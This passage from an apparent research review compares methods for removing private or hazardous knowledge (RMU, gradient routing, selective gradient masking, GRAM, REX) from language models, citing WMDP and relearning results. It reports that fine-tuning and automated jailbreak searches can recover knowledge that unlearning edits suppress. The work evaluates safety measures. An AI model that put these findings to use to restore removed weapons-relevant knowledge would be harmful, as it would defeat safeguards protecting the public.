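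Boglioni and colleagues don't report running Gradient Difference on all the weights or on a random 15% outside the forget mask. Without either comparison, we can't tell how much of OracleGrad's advantage comes from the mask and how much from the objective or its tuning. For example, OracleGrad used half SimNPO's learning rate on the 7B model, which may explain some of the gap in MMLU scores.

### The same objective in the right and wrong place

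Lee and colleagues had already run that kind of control in 2025. They found that unlearning planted facts worked no better in the vectors that held them than in a random set of other vectors. Before they planted those facts, the model had learned only the facts to be retained, so they used that earlier version as the ideal result of unlearning.

To compare the true and random regions fairly, they blended the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions, plotted retention against forgetting, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means the model can forget more for the same loss of retained facts. In the main experiments, the true region's area never exceeded the random region's by more than 0.007. In a further test on artificial personal records, the kind of data LACUNA uses, the area was 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the random one, a difference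 that chance could easily explain (p = 0.44).

Lee and colleagues also tried to give the true region an advantage over the random one. They trained the chosen vectors to make every layer's MLP output match the ideal model's, instead of training on the model's answers. Training the random region could match these outputs about as well as training the true one.

This works because one vector can cancel another. Suppose a planted vector adds 4 points to the logit of a phone number. If a second vector in the same layer is trained to subtract 4 points, the layer's output looks as if the first vector had never learned the number. But the first vector still holds it, and retraining that weakens the second vector would bring the number back. Therefore, neither matching outputs nor the trade-off between forgetting and retention can show whether information was erased or hidden.

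| | LACUNA | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Individual weights | Output vectors of MLP neurons |
| Share that holds the forget set | 15% of maskable weights | 10% of vectors |
| Planting | Continued pretraining mixed with ordinary text | Fine-tuning, after training all weights on the retain set |
| Location of retained facts | Separate masks | Anywhere in the model |
| Comparison | True mask with one objective, other methods without the mask | True and random regions with the same objective |
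| Retain data during unlearning | Used by OracleGrad | Not used |
| Measures | Location of changes, answers, leaks after retraining | Trade-off between forgetting and retention |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. SimNPO's results agree with those of Lee and colleagues, because it suppressed most private answers and usually kept the retained ones without targeting the right weights. Lee and colleagues did not measure resistance to retraining, which is OracleGrad's main advantage in LACUNA.

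LACUNA also makes retention easier for a method that knows the forget mask, because the retained records are in other weights, which the method can leave unchanged. In Lee and colleagues' models, the retained facts could be anywhere, including the true region, so confining changes to that region gave those facts no special protection. Real models are probably more like Lee and colleagues' models, since ordinary training doesn't keep one person's details out of the weights that hold another's.

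Current evidence suggests that limiting unlearning to the weights that hold the private data makes little difference to how well a model forgets that data and retains other knowledge on ordinary tests. It may make the forgetting last longer, but that still needs a direct test. One could run Gradient Difference on LACUNA's true mask, on an equally large random set of weights outside it, and on the whole model, tune each run separately, and then retrain all three models in the same way.

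Two other studies suggest that the choice of weights can matter. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an unlearned model resists retraining when the update concentrates on weights critical for the forget set and avoids those critical for the retain set. On this view, the total distance the weights moved is a poor guide to resistance, because a large change in the wrong weights can damage the model without making the forgetting last. The proposed score has to estimate which weights are critical, since their true location is unknown in ordinary models.

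*Where Identity Lives* applied the same unlearning objective to different layers of vision-language models. Only changing the MLP layers that ranked highest in causal tracing produced substantial forgetting with good retention. Changing random layers also reduced knowledge of the target, but retention collapsed. Layers do different jobs, but two random sets of vectors drawn from the whole model contain a similar mix of layers, so this result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues.

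### Planted records and natural memories

How far LACUNA's results apply to real private data depends on whether ordinary training stores that data in a similar way. Examples memorized in ordinary training also seem to be scattered across the network. Chang and colleagues found that switching off a fixed number of neurons in GPT-2 XL erased a memorized text more effectively when the neurons were spread over many layers than when they all came from one layer. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) similarly concluded that image classifiers often memorize an example in a small set of neurons spread over several layers.

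But natural memories are scattered unevenly. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how Pythia models memorized passages during pretraining and found that the lower layers were the most involved. LACUNA's masks treat all layers except the last two alike, so a method that searches the lower layers first might do better on natural memories than on LACUNA.

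The planted records are also far more repetitive than most private data. The training mixture contains about 3.4 billion tokens of text and questions about 1,200 people, or nearly 3 million tokens per person, while someone's real phone number might appear on two or three web pages. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text kept weakening the model's memory of passages that occurred more than five times, so the model needed the repetition to retain them. Other text had little such effect, on average, on memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer. Frequent and rare memories may therefore need different removal methods.

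How easily a memory can be removed also depends on how closely it resembles ordinary language. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Using attribution to find neurons and then switching them off removed the random strings with little damage, but worked much less well on natural stories. Ghosal and colleagues explain that a model memorizes natural text partly with the features it uses to understand language, and they prove that gradient descent is biased toward this shared solution in a simplified network.

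Phone and license numbers are closer to random strings than birth cities are. This could be another reason SimNPO resisted the attack so well on numbers, though LACUNA wasn't designed to test this. For the same reason, results for license numbers may not carry over to a paragraph about someone's medical history.

Masking gradients can change how a model stores information. Ghosal and colleagues tried a strict version, in which repeated text updated only one set of neurons and all other text updated only the rest. The model learned general language more slowly, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated text still hurt it, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. LACUNA avoids the slow learning by letting ordinary text update every weight. The masked weights therefore hold ordinary abilities as well as private records, and setting 15% of the model's weights to zero would probably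 ruin it. So OracleGrad has to retrain the masked weights, even though it is given the exact location of the records.

Passages that a model memorizes during ordinary training can sometimes be easier to disrupt than planted ones. Eichin and colleagues used checkpoints from early in pretraining to identify a small set of influential weights, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers. They then intervened on those weights in the finished Pythia models and removed memorized passages. This is good evidence that recall depended on those weights, but not that the models stored the passages only there.

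## Hazardous knowledge removed afterwards or confined during training

A model learns virology from thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages that mix facts that could help someone build a weapon with facts about making vaccines. There is no obvious reason for training to concentrate the dangerous facts in a small set of weights, and removing five attention heads hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores on WMDP. Some researchers therefore edit the finished model so that it can't use the knowledge, while others control during training which weights store it.

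### Scrambling the activations in a few layers

The best-known edit is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU works on the activations at one chosen layer. Let h(t) be the edited model's activation vector for token t at that layer, and h₀(t) the original model's. RMU minimizes

L = E_forget‖h(t) − cu‖² + α E_retain‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

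where u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight given to retention. The first term moves the vectors for hazardous text toward a single meaningless point, cu. The second keeps the vectors for ordinary text where they were. If every token of a text about anthrax produces nearly the same vector, later layers receive almost no information about what the text says, so the model can't answer questions about it.

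Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it, so in a model with 32 layers, the other 29 stay unchanged.

The first version of the method, called CUT, used a more meaningful direction. To compute it, Li and colleagues subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", and did the same for other hazardous topics. They tested CUT on two open chat models. Guessing gives a score of 25% on all three tests.

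| | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The average score across general subjects does not show the damage to subjects related to the removed knowledge. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, even though those exams cover introductory material.

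Two tests gave Li and colleagues some reason to think that the knowledge was gone, but both depend on the activations that the edit scrambles. In the first, they trained linear probes to find the right answers in the edited models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. However, a probe can't detect a fact in the weights of a later layer if the scrambled vector no longer triggers it. In the second, they ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded against the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, while the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

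### How much comes back after RMU

Deeb and Roger ran their relearning test on RMU and two other unlearning methods in Llama 3 8B. The targets included the dates of 20th-century events, exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For each target, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, at settings that reduced accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing already gives 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is about 79% of the original's margin over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought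 back most of the dates.

They also planted random birthdays by fine-tuning, then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, which is another reason to be cautious about experiments with planted private data.

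Fine-tuning can undo RMU even on data unrelated to the hazardous subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5 35B, which lowered its WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers with the life-science portions removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. This training is very unlikely to have taught the model virology, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have survived the edit.

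RMU therefore edits a small part of the model to suppress knowledge that is spread widely across it. The three edited layers control whether the model can use what it knows about pathogens.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

The most direct way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. If the filter catches every hazardous text, the model has no hidden knowledge for retraining to recover, but filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents. Only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it discards more than 8% of the training data.

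*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) keeps hazardous texts in the training data but controls which weights learn from them. The whole network processes each text as usual, but the training code masks some of the gradients, as in LACUNA. The developer can concentrate the hazardous knowledge in a designated region by blocking the gradients from hazardous text everywhere else, then delete that region after training.

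The first test used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests or trees, about a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers and routed selected words in these stories to the new neurons. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the damage with a few steps of training on other stories.

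When every forest story was labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing was no more resistant than RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage it had done. But when some forest stories were unlabeled, gradient routing beat filtering. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

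A larger test gave weaker results. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons worsened the model's predictions more on ordinary web text than on biology papers. Cloud and colleagues then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text and retrained it on two biology papers. After this, its loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on biology papers and 0.032 on ordinary text. This means the probability it gave to a typical next token fell by about 17% on biology papers and 3% on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation hardly changed the biology result, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

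### Why unlabeled examples follow the labeled ones

A developer who can label hazardous text well enough to route it could also filter it out. Routing is useful mainly because it can affect text that she failed to label, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In a model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the single word "California" to the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that coordinate was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. It had come to represent places in and around California, although coordinates of the residual stream usually have no particular meaning.

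To see how absorption can work, suppose the model's prediction on hazardous text is a + b, where a comes from the designated weights, b comes from all the others, and the correct value is 1. With squared error, training changes a and b at the same rate, in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. If labeled examples have already raised a to 0.9, unlabeled examples correct the remaining error of 0.1 by raising a and b equally, so b ends at 0.05. Deleting the designated weights then leaves a prediction of 0.05. If a filter had instead discarded the labeled examples and missed the unlabeled ones, b would have risen to 1.

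Absorption happens only if the designated weights are active on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, a design that processes labeled forest stories in one set of modules and everything else in another. It showed no absorption because the modules for forest stories were switched off whenever a story lacked a label.

### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues described an improved version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In every layer, they designate one attention head and 64 neurons for the knowledge they want to remove. They then train differently on each of three kinds of text.

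| Text | Designated weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as hazardous | Active and updated | Active but not updated |
| Unlabeled | Active and updated | Active and updated |
| Labeled as harmless | Switched off | Active and updated |

After training, the researchers set the designated weights to zero. Because the model has been trained to process harmless text without those weights, removing them does much less damage than it did in the 0.7-billion-parameter model.

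In the new version, Shilov and colleagues also mask gradients at a different point. They compute all the gradients normally and discard the unwanted ones just before updating the weights. Cloud and colleagues masked gradients at a layer's activations, which disturbs the training signal for everything earlier in the network and still lets hazardous text change some weights outside the region.

Shilov and colleagues checked for absorption in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They gave the model unlabeled Spanish stories and measured the size of the resulting gradients relative to the size of the weights. The stories mostly affected the designated weights. But the other weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so absorption was incomplete, at least by this measure. The researchers suggest that the direction of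 the updates may matter as well as their size.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which makes up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they contained realistic mistakes. The designated weights numbered about 4.2 million, or 1.7% of the model.

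The comparison used two filtered models trained with the same amount of computation. A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a lot of biology. The table expresses each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that a model trained on all the data would have done equally well with 38% less computation. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on other subjects.

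| | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the saved computation went to training on other articles. Selective gradient masking slowed general learning by 6% (5% in another passage of the paper), but it removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter. At any given level of general knowledge during training, the masked model also had less biology knowledge than the filtered models.

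The relearning test gave the strongest result. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. They also applied RMU to an unfiltered model.

| | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

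The dataset contains only about 137 million tokens of biology, so a model that needs 92 million of them in retraining is close to learning the subject from scratch. This is much better evidence of sparse storage than any ablation of an ordinary model, because little of the knowledge seems to have remained elsewhere in the model for retraining to recover.

Two further results weaken the case somewhat. The masked model had slightly lower general ability, which could by itself slow its relearning of biology. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had about the same general ability, it was only about as resistant to relearning as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had only hidden part of the knowledge.

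The masked model had also never learned much biology. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, perhaps because so few weights could learn from the labeled articles. Most of the protection therefore came from preventing learning, as in a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with 256 designated neurons per layer and fewer blocked gradients. Its penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. This version is better evidence that training can put usable knowledge in a small set of weights and that deleting the set removes most of that knowledge, but they report the relearning test only for the stricter version.

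### Leakage and model size

Shilov and colleagues used the bilingual stories to measure how much unlabeled Spanish a model learns outside the designated weights. In one run, the 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of these two token counts, about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

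Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. If the trend continues, masking would protect large models better than small ones, while filters might need to be more accurate as models learn more from fewer examples.

But the largest of these models has only about 64 million parameters. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, whereas biology and medicine share most of theirs. The measurement may also understate leakage, because deleting weights can make a model give extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even when it retains some knowledge of them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments, but not in this one.

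### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small MLP to every layer for each restricted subject. During training, text about a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer can then switch on each module only for users who need that subject.

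One GRAM experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. A single training run produced five versions of the model, one with every module switched off and four with one module switched on. These versions performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, and took a fifth of the training compute. In further runs with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering, and both methods removed more of the restricted knowledge as the models grew.

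When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the data, the model without the relevant modules did as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. GRAM clearly made better use of incomplete labels, but its model still kept a lot of ability, some of which is general skill with language that no method should remove.

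Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, training a base model without the restricted subjects and then a LoRA adapter for each subject. This worked as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. GRAM did better when labels were missing, and also when several modules were on at once, which made the adapters interfere with one another.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These training methods can't be applied to existing models. For those, Jin and colleagues propose REX (relocating into removable experts), which works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 35B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per token, plus a shared expert that is always on.

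REX has four steps:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that the router favors most strongly for hazardous text compared with ordinary text. Copy them as new experts, and shrink the originals, for example by half.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Ordinary text updates only the original experts and runs with the new ones switched off. Hazardous text may update only the new experts. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones.
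3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers, to clean up what is left.

"Relocating" overstates what the second step does. In four of the six experiments, including the one on biology in Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the new experts to zero. Nothing could move into those experts during this step, so they held only what had already been copied into them. The training changed the original experts and the router instead.

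Which experts were deleted still mattered. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%, averaged over five draws.

### What the deletion left behind

The table follows the WMDP biology scores of three models through the procedure.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
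|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU cleanup added | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |

The deletion alone left about 65% of the original margin over guessing in Qwen3.5, 67% in Intern-S2 and 84% in Gemma 4. For cybersecurity, it left between 56% and 90%. Jin and colleagues had picked the most specialized experts in every layer, weakened the originals, and trained the model to keep the two kinds of text apart, yet most of the measured knowledge stayed in other parameters. Ordinary training seems to spread hazardous knowledge widely, or at least to store it with a lot of redundancy. Some of the remaining score may also come from general biology, which can help a model work out answers.

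In the main result for Qwen3.5, removing the new experts from the cleaned model lowers its score by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues conclude that those experts store the hazardous knowledge, but before the cleanup, removing them lowered the score by only 18.9 points.

The difference may come from redundancy, with the new experts holding copies of facts that the rest of the model could also supply until RMU suppressed them. The new experts may also weaken RMU's effect, which is to scramble hazardous text through the original experts in layers 7 to 9. When the new experts are in place, the router sends most hazardous text to them instead, so later layers could use the knowledge they already hold. Restoring the new experts only in layers 7 to 9 would help separate the two explanations. If most of the 48.4 points returned, much of the knowledge would be outside the new experts.

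Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the 250 million tokens of instructions that excluded life sciences. The order of the steps made a large difference.

| WMDP biology after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after the deletion | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

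Jin and colleagues recommend the procedure in the last row. With it, the score in Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while with RMU, the strongest of nine other unlearning methods, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. They attribute the difference to the router, which sends any related text in the fine-tuning data to the new experts, so removing those experts also removes the resulting changes.

The middle row matters more for a model with public weights, because people who download it receive it without the new experts and can fine-tune it directly. Fine-tuning returned the scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to where they had been before the cleanup, at 62.9% and 64.3%. It seems to have undone the RMU step and left the effect of the deletion intact, as one would expect if RMU hides knowledge and the deletion removes it. This is a mild test, though, because someone who wanted the knowledge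 back would fine-tune on biology.

### What each approach costs

Methods that act during pretraining need labels for a large share of the training data. Absorption makes missed documents less harmful, but a harmless document with the wrong label still trains the weights that the developer will delete. When Shilov and colleagues varied label quality, masking had its largest advantage over filtering when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text, and no clear advantage when it caught all of it. RMU and REX need only a sample of hazardous text. For biology in Qwen3.5, REX's training step used 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million tokens of ordinary text.

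Only a developer who is about to train a model from scratch can use selective gradient masking or GRAM, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would add complexity that leading developers may not want. They also do not know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. REX's scores depended heavily on whether the removable experts were in place during fine-tuning, which gives some reason to worry about this.

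Every method that resisted retraining also lowered accuracy in neighboring fields. REX lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on ten biology and health subjects from 86.9% to 66.9%, and on all other subjects from 81.7% to 79.0%. In Intern-S2, the full procedure lowered the biology and health score from 88.7% to 68.2%. The same RMU cleanup without the deletion lowered it only to 85.8%, but fine-tuning reversed that edit and not the full procedure. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a model that keeps all its knowledge of ordinary virology keeps much of what a weapon maker would need.

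For the same reason, it isn't always clear that the knowledge should be removed. Li and colleagues included chemistry in WMDP but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They also warn that removing knowledge of cyberattacks may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest serving the edited model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. GRAM and REX are designed for this arrangement, since one set of weights can serve both groups. The strictest form of selective gradient masking suits it less well, because its full version never learned much biology.

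None of these methods prevents a user from supplying the missing information, for example by pasting a virology paper into the prompt and asking the model to reason about it. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is.
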